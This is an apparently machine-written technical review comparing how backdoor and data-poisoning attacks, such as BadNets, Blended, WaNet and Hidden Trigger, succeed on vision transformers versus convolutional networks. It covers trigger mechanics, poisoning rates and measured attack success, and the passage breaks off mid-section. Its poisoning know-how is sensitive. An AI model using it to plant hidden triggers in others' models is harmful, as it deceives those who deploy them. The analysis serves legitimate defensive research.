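# Backdoors in vision transformers and convolutional networks compared

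## How a patch trigger travels through each architecture

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that makes the model output a chosen class whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. The model behaves normally on all other pictures, so a user who tests it on ordinary images finds nothing wrong. The trigger can be as plain as a small white square. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a traffic-sign detector that classified most stop signs correctly but output "speed limit" when a stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. They tested it on a real stop sign near their office with a note on it, and the detector output "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

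Research on backdoors first developed around convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by sliding small filters over it. Since 2020 they have had a serious competitor in the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into squares and passes information between all of them at once. The two designs process a small trigger patch differently from the first layer on, which raises the questions of whether one is easier to backdoor and whether a defense that works on one will work on the other. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defenses that do well on CNNs do much worse on ViTs, but *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) found that a defense that blacks out part of the image worked better on ViTs than on CNNs.

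### Poisoning, and how researchers measure it

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some images and, in most attacks, change the labels of those images to the class they want the network to predict, called the target class. A network trained on this data learns both its ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the target class. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training images that are poisoned. An attack is dirty-label if the poisoned images have false labels and clean-label if every label is still correct.

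Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. A good attack leaves clean accuracy unchanged and raises ASR towards 100%.

ASR and poisoning rate can both mislead, depending on which images are counted. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 10%. Subramanya and colleagues count only images from one chosen source class, and their clean models score 0%. They also added 600 poisoned images, all with the target label, to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Those 600 images were 0.05% of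 the data but roughly a third of the target class.

The attacker's assumed power also differs between papers. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker trains the model and may change the batch size or even set the weights by hand, as long as the model keeps the agreed architecture and passes the user's accuracy check. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few images. Adding about 50 images to a set of around 600,000 face pictures gave an ASR above 90%. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, assumed an attacker with intermediate power, who supplies poisoned samples but cannot change the architecture, the training settings or the way the model runs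 afterwards. This last scenario best suits a comparison of architectures, since a victim can train two different networks on the same poisoned images.

### The standard attacks

Five attacks come up again and again in the comparisons between transformers and CNNs.

In **BadNets**, the simplest attack, the attacker pastes a fixed pattern at a fixed place in an image and changes the label. The poisoned image is x·(1 − m) + p·m, computed pixel by pixel, where x is the original image, p is the pattern, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues' backdoored network classified more than 99% of triggered images as the attacker intended.

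**Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture k into the whole image x, giving α·k + (1 − α)·x. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as patterns. The attacker can use a faint blend in training, where people might look at the pictures, and a stronger one at test time.

**ReFool** adds a faint reflection to the image, like that of a room in a window. Liu, Ma and colleagues (*Reflection Backdoor*, 2020) left all labels correct, used many different reflections, and reached an ASR of at least 75% while poisoning less than 3.27% of the training data. Doan and colleagues changed the labels when they ran ReFool, so their version is an easier attack.

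*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image very slightly with one fixed, smooth warp, rather than adding anything to it. Networks trained on these images without further changes learned pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. *WaNet* therefore adds a "noise mode" to training, which the attacker controls, in which images with a randomly disturbed warp keep their true labels.

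The **Hidden Trigger** attack is unusual because the trigger never appears in the training data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) take a picture of the target class and change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, until a pretrained network's internal features for it are close to those for a source-class picture with the trigger pasted on. The poisoned picture looks normal and is correctly labeled. The attack works when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network, but *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes it as ineffective against networks trained from scratch.

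BadNets and Hidden Trigger use a patch trigger, which occupies a small region of the image, while Blended, ReFool and WaNet use a distributed trigger, which covers the whole image. The rest of this section follows a patch trigger, a 16×16 white square, because the two architectures differ most clearly in how they handle this type.

### Through a convolutional network

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, typically 3×3 pixels, across its input. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to the corner of the white square does so wherever the attacker pastes the square.

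No unit in the first layer receives input from the whole square, though. Units on its border respond to an edge, and units inside it respond to plain white. The region of the input that can influence a unit is called its receptive field. This is 3 pixels wide after one 3×3 layer, and each further layer adds one pixel on either side, so after n layers that move one pixel at a time (stride 1) the width is 2n + 1. The eighth layer, with a width of 17 pixels, is the first in which a single unit can receive information from the entire trigger. After n layers, the trigger can have changed the values at (16 + 2n)² positions, and all values farther away are the same as for the clean image.

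Real networks get there sooner because they shrink the map along the way. A pooling layer replaces a small neighborhood with its maximum or mean, and a strided convolution skips positions. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) give the general rule in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The width is 1 plus the sum, over all layers, of (filter size − 1) × the product of all earlier strides, so one stride of 2 doubles what each later layer adds. They computed widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 483 pixels for ResNet-50. Both networks have a total stride of 32, which reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 map, and in ResNet-50 even the receptive fields of the map's corner positions cover the whole image.

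Units in a deep CNN can receive input from the whole image, so the lack of a global view can't explain any difference between the architectures. But these units are not equally sensitive to every pixel in their receptive field. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much a unit's output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels in the middle of the field reach the unit by many more paths than pixels at the rim, so influence falls off from the center in a bell curve. The width of that curve grows only with the square root of depth. In the simplest case, 3×3 filters with equal weights, its standard deviation after n layers is √(2n/3) pixels. This is 4 pixels at 24 layers, where the theoretical field is 49 pixels wide, and 8 pixels at 96 layers, where the field is 193 pixels wide.

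Training widens the effective receptive field, but it stays smaller than the theoretical one. A network trained on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images had a theoretical field of 74×74 and still did not use the full image. In a street-scene network with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the effective diameter grew from about 100 to about 150 during training. These measurements are averages over ordinary inputs. Poisoned training favors strong weights on the trigger's pixels, and a unit could be unusually sensitive to one pattern even if the average field follows a bell curve.

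Gu and colleagues looked for such units and found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in their digit classifier, where the trigger always sat in the same corner at the same size. In their traffic-sign network, where the sticker appeared at many scales and angles, they found dedicated neurons only in the last convolutional layer. Three groups of neurons there fired only when the trigger was present. They guess that the network assembled its trigger detector step by step, as it does its detectors for ordinary objects.

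Finally, a ResNet averages each channel over the 7×7 map and feeds the averages to a linear classifier. Each of the 49 positions has a weight of 1/49, about 2%, whatever it contains. If the trigger strongly affects only one position, its activation there must be 48 times the mean of the others to contribute as much to the channel's average as they do together. This is much easier in a channel that is inactive on clean images, because the other positions contribute nothing and the linear layer can scale up the trigger's signal. In both cases, the trigger can dominate only through a large activation.

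An experiment in *BadNets* strengthened the trigger's signal directly, although its network ended in fully connected layers rather than an average. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the three groups of trigger neurons, then simulated a victim retraining the network on Swedish road signs. Accuracy on triggered signs was 61.6% without the boost, 45.1% with a factor of 20, and 30.8% with a factor of 100. Clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then to 59.4%.

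### Through a vision transformer

The ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first cuts a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. The literature calls these squares patches, but they are called cells here to avoid confusion with the patch trigger. Each cell holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix, the same for all cells, to produce a vector called a token. It then adds a learned position code to each token, because attention would otherwise have no information about where the cell came from. The model also adds one more token to the 196, the CLS token, which starts out the same for every image. Attention adds information from the other tokens to it in successive layers, and the classifier takes only the CLS token as input.

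With its top-left corner at (0,0), the 16-pixel square trigger fills exactly one cell of the grid. Several papers call such a grid-aligned trigger "patch-wise". Its token contains no information from the image underneath, so the same vector enters the network in every triggered image.

If the square moves to (8,8), it covers pixels 8 to 23 in both directions, and the cell boundaries at 16 cut it into four 8×8 pieces. Each of the four cells then contains 64 of the trigger's 256 pixels and 192 pixels of ordinary picture. Because the first step is a matrix multiplication, each token is the sum of a fixed part from the trigger and a part that changes from image to image. The network has to learn four partial patterns, each in a different corner of its cell. The 30×30 trigger that Subramanya and colleagues used touches at least four cells wherever it is placed, and in most positions it touches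 nine.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the common ViT-Base model. Each layer has a self-attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

Self-attention works as follows. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix Z, and multiply it by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V. Then

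Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Row i of QKᵀ / √d holds the scores that token i gives to all tokens. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Token i then receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. ViT-Base runs 12 such operations, called heads, side by side in every layer, with d = 64.

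The exponential makes it possible for one token to take nearly everything. Say that one of the 196 cell tokens scores s higher than the other 195, which all tie (leaving out the CLS token's own score, which hardly matters). Its share of the weight is

e^s / (e^s + 195)

The trigger token's attention weight is 0.5% at s = 0, the same as any other token's. It rises to 43% at s = 5, passes one half at about s = 5.3, and reaches 94% at s = 8. In a ResNet's 7×7 average, each position has a weight of 2% however large its activation is. Attention weights depend on the content of each token, so a trigger can dominate what another token receives even if its value vector is of ordinary size.

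The same arithmetic shows that misalignment might or might not matter. If the four pieces of a split trigger each scored 5 above the other tokens, together they would take 76% of the attention, more than the single aligned token. If the score shrank with the amount of trigger in the cell, to 1.25 each, together they would take 7%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on what the model has learned.

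An attention head can put 94% of its weight on the trigger and still change little, if the value vector is small or the residual stream is much larger than the head's output. Timing also matters. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared how much of a token's vector is copied unchanged to the next layer with how much is newly computed. In the first half of a ViT, the CLS token is mostly copied forward while the cell tokens change a good deal, and in the second half this reverses. They also found that the lowest layers contain some heads that attend to distant tokens and others that attend only to nearby ones. A trigger in one corner can therefore affect a token in the opposite corner after a single layer, but the CLS token, which decides the class, may pick it up only much later.

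Karayalçin and colleagues measured the average change that a trigger causes in the activations of a backdoored ViT, then added that change to the activations for clean images. For triggers with a fixed pattern, adding it to all tokens produced the target class from the earliest layers on. Adding it only to the CLS token had almost no effect in early layers, then became effective within a span of two or three layers, at a depth that varied with the attack. The trigger information seems to stay in the tokens for the patches where the trigger appears until it is passed to the CLS token.

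### What each design leads one to expect

Nothing so far shows which architecture is easier to backdoor. The transformer may be easier because softmax lets a single cell out of 196 dominate an entire weighted average. In that case, the same poisoned data should give the transformer a higher ASR, mostly for small patches. But the convolutional network may be easier because its filters are good at detecting small, sharp, repeated patterns, and the digit classifier in *BadNets* had first-layer filters for such a pattern. If both architectures reach nearly 100% ASR, the difference in mechanism may not be visible in ASR at all.

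A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so a trigger should still activate most of the units that detect it after it moves. The activations match exactly only when the trigger shifts by a multiple of the total stride (32 pixels in ResNet-50) and stays away from the image border. In a ViT, shifting the trigger by a whole number of grid cells preserves its content within each token and changes only the position embeddings, but shifting it by half a cell produces tokens that the model may never have seen in training. If the grid matters, attack success rate (ASR) should fall much more for half-cell shifts than for whole-cell shifts.

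A patch trigger should be easier for defenses to find and remove in a transformer than in a convolutional network. If the CLS token draws heavily on one cell, a map of its attention should highlight that cell. Findings by Raghu and colleagues give this some support. In the last block of a ViT, a token still resembles its own part of the image most, while a position in a ResNet's final map resembles a broad area. If a trigger is aligned to the grid, deleting its cell would also remove the whole trigger before it reached another token.

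This reasoning doesn't apply to distributed triggers. A blended cartoon or a slight warp alters nearly all 196 cells, so no single token needs to stand out, and removing a handful of them leaves most of the trigger in place. The convolutional network's average over 49 positions is well suited to adding up weak evidence from across the image. So if competition between tokens is the mechanism, any advantage transformers give to an attacker or a defender should appear with patches and shrink or disappear with Blended, ReFool and WaNet.

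## Measured attack success on the same poisoned data

If competition between tokens makes a transformer easier to backdoor, its attack success rate (ASR) should be higher than that of a CNN trained on the same poisoned images, mainly for small patches. At least four groups have made this comparison, and they disagree about which architecture is more vulnerable. Much of the disagreement comes from how much of each network they trained and for how long.

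### Fine-tuned models close to 100%

Doan and colleagues started with models pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images), because large transformers overfit when trained from scratch on small datasets. They poisoned and relabeled less than 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), GTSRB (43 German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), then fine-tuned the models on these datasets. The transformers were the original ViT and DeiT, a version whose training recipe also works on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The CNNs were VGG11, ResNet-18 and BiT ("Big Transfer"), a ResNet designed for large-scale pretraining.

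With BadNets, the ViT's ASR ranged from 96.5% to 98.5%, and the CNNs' from 88.6% to 97.2%. The ViT had the highest ASR on all three datasets, but it beat the best CNN by only 1.1 to 1.7 points. DeiT beat the CNNs on two datasets and fell slightly below ResNet-18 and BiT on TinyImageNet. The lowest CNN results all came from VGG11, which trailed the other two CNNs by about 8 points on TinyImageNet, a larger gap than the ViT's lead over the best CNN on any dataset.

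With WaNet, every model on every dataset had an attack success rate above 98%. Doan and colleagues report similar results for ReFool and for a single-pixel trigger.

ASR can't go above 100%, so it differs little between models that have all learned the backdoor well, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose ASR follows a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the strength of the link between trigger and target class. Raising s from 0 to 1 lifts ASR from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On this scale, the ViT's 1.3-point lead over ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a lead of about 15 points in the middle of the curve.

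The lead may still be noise, because Doan and colleagues report one number for each model and dataset, and a second training run could plausibly move it by a point. Their experiment shows that transformers are no safer than CNNs against an attacker who can poison several percent of the data. Ranking the architectures requires a weaker attack, with fewer poisoned images, a fainter trigger or less training.

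### A faint picture reverses the order

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention*, used less training. They took pretrained ResNets and DeiTs and fine-tuned them on ImageNet for a single epoch (one pass through the data), at a learning rate of 0.00001 and with 10% of the images poisoned. Their patch triggers were white squares in the top-left corner, aligned with the transformer's grid. Their distributed trigger was the Hello Kitty picture from the Blended attack, mixed in at a strength α of 0.02 or 0.04 during training and 0.2 at test time. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

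| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square | 91.5 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| 24-pixel square | 92.7 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| 32-pixel square | 93.5 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Blended, α = 0.02 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| Blended, α = 0.04 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 |

When the trigger is a square aligned with the patch grid, attack success is 1 to 5 points higher on the DeiTs than on the convolutional networks. This advantage disappears when the square overlaps several grid cells. With the faintest blended trigger, attack success is 73 points lower on the DeiTs.

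At α = 0.02, blending changes a pixel by at most 5 of 255 brightness levels. Doubling that to 10 levels raised the DeiTs' ASR by more than 70 points and left them only 4 to 8 points behind the ResNets. The DeiTs' ASR at α = 0.02 was evidently very sensitive to small changes in the set-up, so the 73-point gap is weak evidence of how the architectures compare in general.

The direction of the gap fits one expectation, that a ResNet's average over 49 positions is good at adding up weak evidence from the whole image. But the attack also reduced the ResNets' clean accuracy more. At α = 0.02, it fell from 69.1% to 58.7% for ResNet-18 and from 76.1% to 69.2% for ResNet-50, while both DeiTs lost less than one point. A victim who checks accuracy would probably notice a loss of 10 points.

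One possible reason is that a tenth of the training images carried the target label, about 100 times the usual share of an ImageNet class. The trigger is so faint that these images look almost the same as clean ones. A network that shifts towards the target class before it can tell poisoned images from clean ones will start to mislabel clean images. If so, the ResNets may simply have changed more than the DeiTs in that one epoch.

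The stronger blend used at test time also affects the measured success rate. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained and tested two CNNs on Blended triggers of different strengths. They found that a network that learns a weak trigger tends to respond to stronger ones as well. The ResNets' 95% therefore shows that they learned something from the faint blend, but not that the faint blend itself would fool them 95% of the time.

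### Training only the last layer

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, came at the question from the opposite side, with very few poisoned images and very little of the network open to change. They added their 600 poisoned images to ImageNet, froze the pretrained backbone (everything except the last layer) and trained only the final linear layer, for ten epochs. They repeated this for ten pairs of source and target classes and averaged the ASR:

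| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 63.0 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 69.6 |
| Hidden Trigger | 55.0 | 41.8 | 34.8 | 61.4 |
| WaNet | 12.8 | 26.0 | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Average | 43.6 | 41.3 | 39.8 | 57.6 |

None of these values is close to 100%, and ViT-Base has the highest ASR in every row. This is the clearest evidence that a transformer is easier to backdoor, but the frozen backbone affects how the results should be interpreted.

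A frozen backbone turns each image into a fixed vector of features, h. The last layer gives class c the score w_c·h + b_c, and the poisoned images can affect only the weights w_c and the offsets b_c. The target class outscores the source class when u·h + β is positive, where u = w_target − w_source and β = b_target − b_source. A clean image of the source class should keep its label, so its u·h + β must be negative. Pasting the trigger changes the features by δ, and the attack works only if u·(h + δ) + β is positive. Training must therefore find a u for which the trigger's effect, u·δ, is larger than the margin by which the clean image was correct, −(u·h + β).

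Whether such a direction exists depends on the backbone. If the square shifts the features of every image in much the same way, the last layer can learn to detect it from a few hundred examples. But if the backbone learned to ignore colored squares during pretraining, δ is small or its direction varies from image to image, and no choice of u works. The filters and attention heads learned nothing about the trigger, so the experiment measures how easily the last layer can detect it from features that the network learned before the attack.

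Freezing the backbone puts a CNN at a particular disadvantage. The backdoored digit classifier in *BadNets* had filters dedicated to its trigger, but a frozen ResNet can't learn new filters. A 30×30 trigger patch, which covers under 2% of the image, has to pass through the existing filters and then through an average over 49 positions. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that transformer blocks preserve low-level detail deep into the network. That would explain their result, but it concerns pretrained features, not how easily a transformer learns a trigger.

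The set-up is still realistic, because many people download a backbone and train only a new last layer on their own data. For them, the ViT seems to be the riskier choice. Fine-tuning the whole network is closer to the experiments of Doan and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues, where the success rate of patch attacks was a few points higher on transformers.

### Which gaps exceed the noise

The results behind the averages in the last table vary widely. For the Hidden Trigger attack, Subramanya and colleagues list the result for each class pair in the appendix to their 2022 paper. ViT-Base's ASR ranged from 32%, when the attack aimed to have can openers classified as cockatoos, to 84%, when it aimed to have electric locomotives classified as tiger beetles. ResNet-50's ranged from 6% to 60%. The standard deviations over the ten pairs were 15.4 points for ViT-Base, 17.3 for ResNet-50 and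 11.5 for ResNet-18. Each ASR was also measured on only 50 validation images, so it can only change in steps of 2 points.

With so much spread, a gap of 20 points between two averages might look like chance. But Subramanya and colleagues point out that each pair is a separate task, easy or hard depending on how similar the classes are, and all architectures faced the same ten tasks. It makes more sense to subtract one network's ASR from the other's within each pair and then look at the ten differences:

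| Hidden Trigger comparison | Mean difference | First network higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base minus ResNet-50 | 26.6 points | 9 of 10 pairs, 1 tie | 13 to 40 |
| ViT-Base minus ResNet-18 | 19.6 points | 8 of 10 pairs | 7 to 33 |
| ResNet-18 minus ResNet-50 | 7.0 points | 7 of 10 pairs | −6 to 20 |

ViT-Base's lead over both ResNets is larger than the variation between pairs can explain. The difference between the two ResNets is not.

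The appendix has no such list for VGG16. ViT-Base leads VGG16 by 6.4 points on Hidden Trigger and 6.6 points on BadNets. The mean differences in the table each have a standard error of almost 6 points, so if the differences from VGG16 vary about as much, both leads could easily be due to chance. The data therefore support a conclusion about ViT-Base and ResNets, but only weakly support one about ViT-Base and CNNs in general.

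The intervals also don't account for variation between pretrained backbones. All ten class pairs used the same backbone for each architecture, so the experiment compares one ViT-Base with one ResNet-50. The trigger might be much easier or harder to read in a ResNet-50 pretrained with different image augmentation, and testing more class pairs would not reveal that.

### A comparison over many settings

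Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran more than 3,000 experiments, mostly to test defenses, and they also report how well the attacks did with no defense in place. Their CNNs were ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the output of many earlier ones. They compared these with ViT-B/16, the common ViT-Base with 16-pixel cells. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data. The average attack success rates, in percent, were:

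| Dataset and attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 99.3 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Blended | 49.6 | 51.2 | 37.0 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 45.3 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 45.5 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 79.8 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet, Blended | 89.8 | 84.7 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 68.1 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 47.9 |

In these results, patch triggers succeed no more often on the ViT than on the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, attack success is close to 100% for all four networks. On ImageNet, where there is room for a difference, attack success on the ViT is about the same as on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 and slightly lower than on VGG-19.

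On CIFAR-100, the Blended attack succeeds 99.5% of the time on the ViT but only 37% to 51% on the CNNs, the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found. The CNNs' clean accuracy also fell by 10 to 18 points compared with training on clean data, while the ViT's didn't change, so some of the CNN runs may have gone badly. On ImageNet, the same attack barely reduced the CNNs' accuracy, and its success rate on them came within a few points of its rate on the ViT. The large gap on Blended in each study therefore doesn't look like a stable property of the architectures.

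WaNet has an ASR of only about 50% on the ViT, but it is just as weak on ResNet-18. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, its ASR is 99.3% on VGG-19 but 56.4% on ResNet-18, which is also a CNN, and 54.4% on the ViT. Whether a network is a CNN is therefore a poor predictor of WaNet's success on it. Doan and colleagues measured ASRs of 98% or more. The gap is probably due to how each group trained its models and how many images it poisoned, since the ResNet-18 results differ between the two groups as much as the ViT results do.

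The table averages over very different poisoning rates, so an ASR of 50% could mean that half of the triggered images fooled the model at every rate, or that nearly all did at high rates and nearly none at low ones. ResNet-18's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 57.7% after training on clean data but 64% to 65% after training on poisoned data. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved accuracy, so the gap may reflect variation between single runs.

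Abad and colleagues also tested two attacks in which the attacker computes the trigger pattern instead of drawing it. Both were less successful against the ViT on CIFAR-100. The clean-label attack Narcissus reached 47% on the ViT and 61% to 84% on the CNNs, while AdvDoor reached 96% on the ViT and at least 99% on the CNNs. Attackers compute such patterns using a neural network, so these figures may partly reflect how closely that network resembled the victim's.

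*BackdoorBench* includes ViT-B/16 among its four models, but Wu and colleagues' analysis of architecture covers only the three CNNs. BadNets worked especially well on a VGG-19, while WaNet and two other attacks whose triggers vary from image to image generally did worse on it than on a ResNet and a ConvNeXt (a more recent CNN). Unlike the VGG-19, the other two CNNs have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these may amplify the trigger's signal. Transformers have residual connections too. In the frozen-backbone experiment, VGG16 had by far the lowest ASR on WaNet, so part of the ViT's advantage over it there may come from residual connections rather than self-attention. The MNIST result, where WaNet did much better on VGG-19 than on ResNet-18, counts against this explanation.

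### How few poisoned images are enough

Lowering the poisoning rate is the obvious way to get away from the ceiling. Yuan and colleagues did this for DeiT-Tiny with the 16-pixel white square:

| Poisoning rate | 10% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Reducing the poisoning rate from 10% to 2% lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by two percentage points, but reducing it to 1% lowered the ASR to 0.02%. That is less than random guessing among 1,000 classes would give, so the model had not learned the backdoor at all. Yuan and colleagues didn't run the same test on a ResNet, so the result can't show that transformers need more poisoned data than CNNs.

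It also can't be a general threshold for transformers. One percent of ImageNet is about 13,000 images, but ViT-Base reached 69.6% attack success with 600 poisoned images in the frozen-backbone experiment. Subramanya and colleagues trained for ten epochs rather than one, used a learning rate 100 times higher, and pasted a trigger with 3.5 times the area. Their attack also only had to work on one source class, which is easier for the last layer to learn than an attack on all classes.

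The form of the trigger also matters. With the same training schedule and only 0.2% of images poisoned, a 16-pixel pattern that Yuan and colleagues had optimized to attract attention still gave an ASR of 95% on DeiT-Tiny. The white square failed with 1% of images poisoned because one short epoch was not enough to learn the square from that many examples. It is unknown whether ten epochs would have been enough.

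For CNNs, Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. Without a defense, ASR rose with the poisoning rate for most attacks. They also compared several ways of choosing which images to poison, which had a clear effect at 1% but made little difference at 10%. They note that results with randomly chosen images often fluctuate a lot between repetitions. Comparing architectures is therefore difficult, because a difference could show up at low poisoning rates, where a single run is least reliable.

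### Pretraining, learning rate and size

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two ResNet-18 models, one pretrained on ImageNet and one trained from random weights. The BadNets images formed a fairly isolated cluster in the pretrained model but were mixed in with the clean images in the other. The architecture and the attack were the same, so the initial weights alone can change how a network represents a backdoor.

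The experiments of Doan, Yuan and Subramanya and their colleagues all began with pretrained models, so they don't show how a ViT and a CNN would compare if both learned from scratch on poisoned data. Doan and colleagues' results partly control for pretraining, because BiT had the same pretraining data as the ViT and nearly the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The ViT's ASR on BadNets was 1.5 to 9.5 points higher than VGG11's but at most 1.7 points higher than BiT's, so little of its lead remained against a CNN of similar quality.

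None of these comparisons varies the learning rate. Yuan and colleagues used the same rate for ResNets and DeiTs, but the same rate doesn't produce the same amount of learning in different architectures. The clean accuracies suggest that the ResNets changed more. With the 16-pixel square, ResNet-50 lost 3 points of clean accuracy and DeiT-Small lost about half a point. If the DeiTs learned more slowly, that could explain their failure on the faint blend and DeiT-Tiny's sudden collapse at 1% poison. It would not explain their lead on aligned squares, because slower learning would have worked against that lead.

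How fast a network learns a backdoor also depends on the trigger. Wu and colleagues tracked the training loss of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that it usually fitted poisoned images much faster than clean ones. With BadNets, however, it sometimes fitted the poisoned images more slowly. They think the BadNets patch was too small to survive the random changes made to images during training. Stopping a CNN's training after one epoch may therefore make a blended image look like a more effective trigger than a patch, because a comparison at that point mixes how fast the network learns the backdoor with how vulnerable it eventually becomes.

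**Model size.** ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million. Subramanya and colleagues also trained a ViT-Small, with roughly 22 million, from scratch on ImageNet before attacking it. Its ASR was 69.0% for BadNets, 56.2% for Hidden Trigger and 27.4% for WaNet. On the two patch attacks, ViT-Small's ASR was higher than ResNet-50's, by 17 points for BadNets and 21 for Hidden Trigger. On WaNet, ViT-Base had a higher ASR than every CNN, but ViT-Small was between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

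This pattern is consistent with competition between tokens, which should help patch attacks but not warping attacks. The evidence is limited to one small transformer with a frozen backbone, but size does not seem to explain the lead on patches. A network also doesn't need much capacity to learn a trigger. When Zhu and colleagues attached a two-layer convolutional shortcut to a larger CNN, the shortcut had a higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the larger CNN in the first epochs, under five attacks.

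**Trigger size.** In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, enlarging the square trigger from 16 to 32 pixels per side quadrupled its area and raised ASR by 1 to 2.5 points in all four networks. DeiT-Small's lead over ResNet-50 was 2.2 points at 16 pixels, 1.1 at 24 and 3.1 at 32. If softmax attention helps the attack mainly when triggers are very small, the lead should have shrunk as the square grew, but it was largest at 32 pixels. However, all the ASRs are above 90%, which may leave too little room for a trend to show.

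On patches, the transformer is ahead in three of the four studies, though only narrowly in the two that used ordinary fine-tuning. On distributed triggers the order changes from study to study:

| Study | What was trained | Trigger | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | Pretrained models, fine-tuned on small datasets, under 10% poison | BadNets patch | ViT, by 1 to 2 points over the best CNN |
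| Doan and colleagues | Same | WaNet | Neither; all above 98% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pretrained models, one epoch on ImageNet, 10% poison | Aligned white square | DeiT, by 1 to 5 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | Same | Blended | ResNet, by 73 points at α = 0.02 and 4 to 8 at α = 0.04 |
| Subramanya and colleagues | Last layer only, 600 poisoned images | BadNets and Hidden Trigger patches | ViT, clearly over ResNets, doubtfully over VGG16 |
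| Subramanya and colleagues | Same | WaNet | ViT-Base; ViT-Small is level with the ResNets |
| Abad and colleagues | Models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 0.5% to 20% poison | BadNets patch | Neither |
| Abad and colleagues | Same | Blended | ViT, by about 50 points on CIFAR-100 and 1 on ImageNet |
| Abad and colleagues | Same | WaNet | No consistent order; DenseNet-121 on ImageNet |

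## Replacing attention with other ways of mixing patches

When an attack could train only the last layer, ViT-Base had a higher attack success rate than either ResNet. Attention isn't the only possible cause, because ViT-Base also has no convolutional stages, classifies from a single token and was trained with a different recipe. For a narrower test, Subramanya and colleagues trained two versions of ViT-Small from scratch on ImageNet, one with self-attention and one with a simpler layer in its place, and attacked both in the same way.

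### The swap in ViT-Small

The simpler layer comes from ResMLP, an image classifier without attention. In both designs, each token receives a weighted sum of information from all the tokens:

Attention: token i receives Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(Z) vⱼ

ResMLP: token i receives Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ

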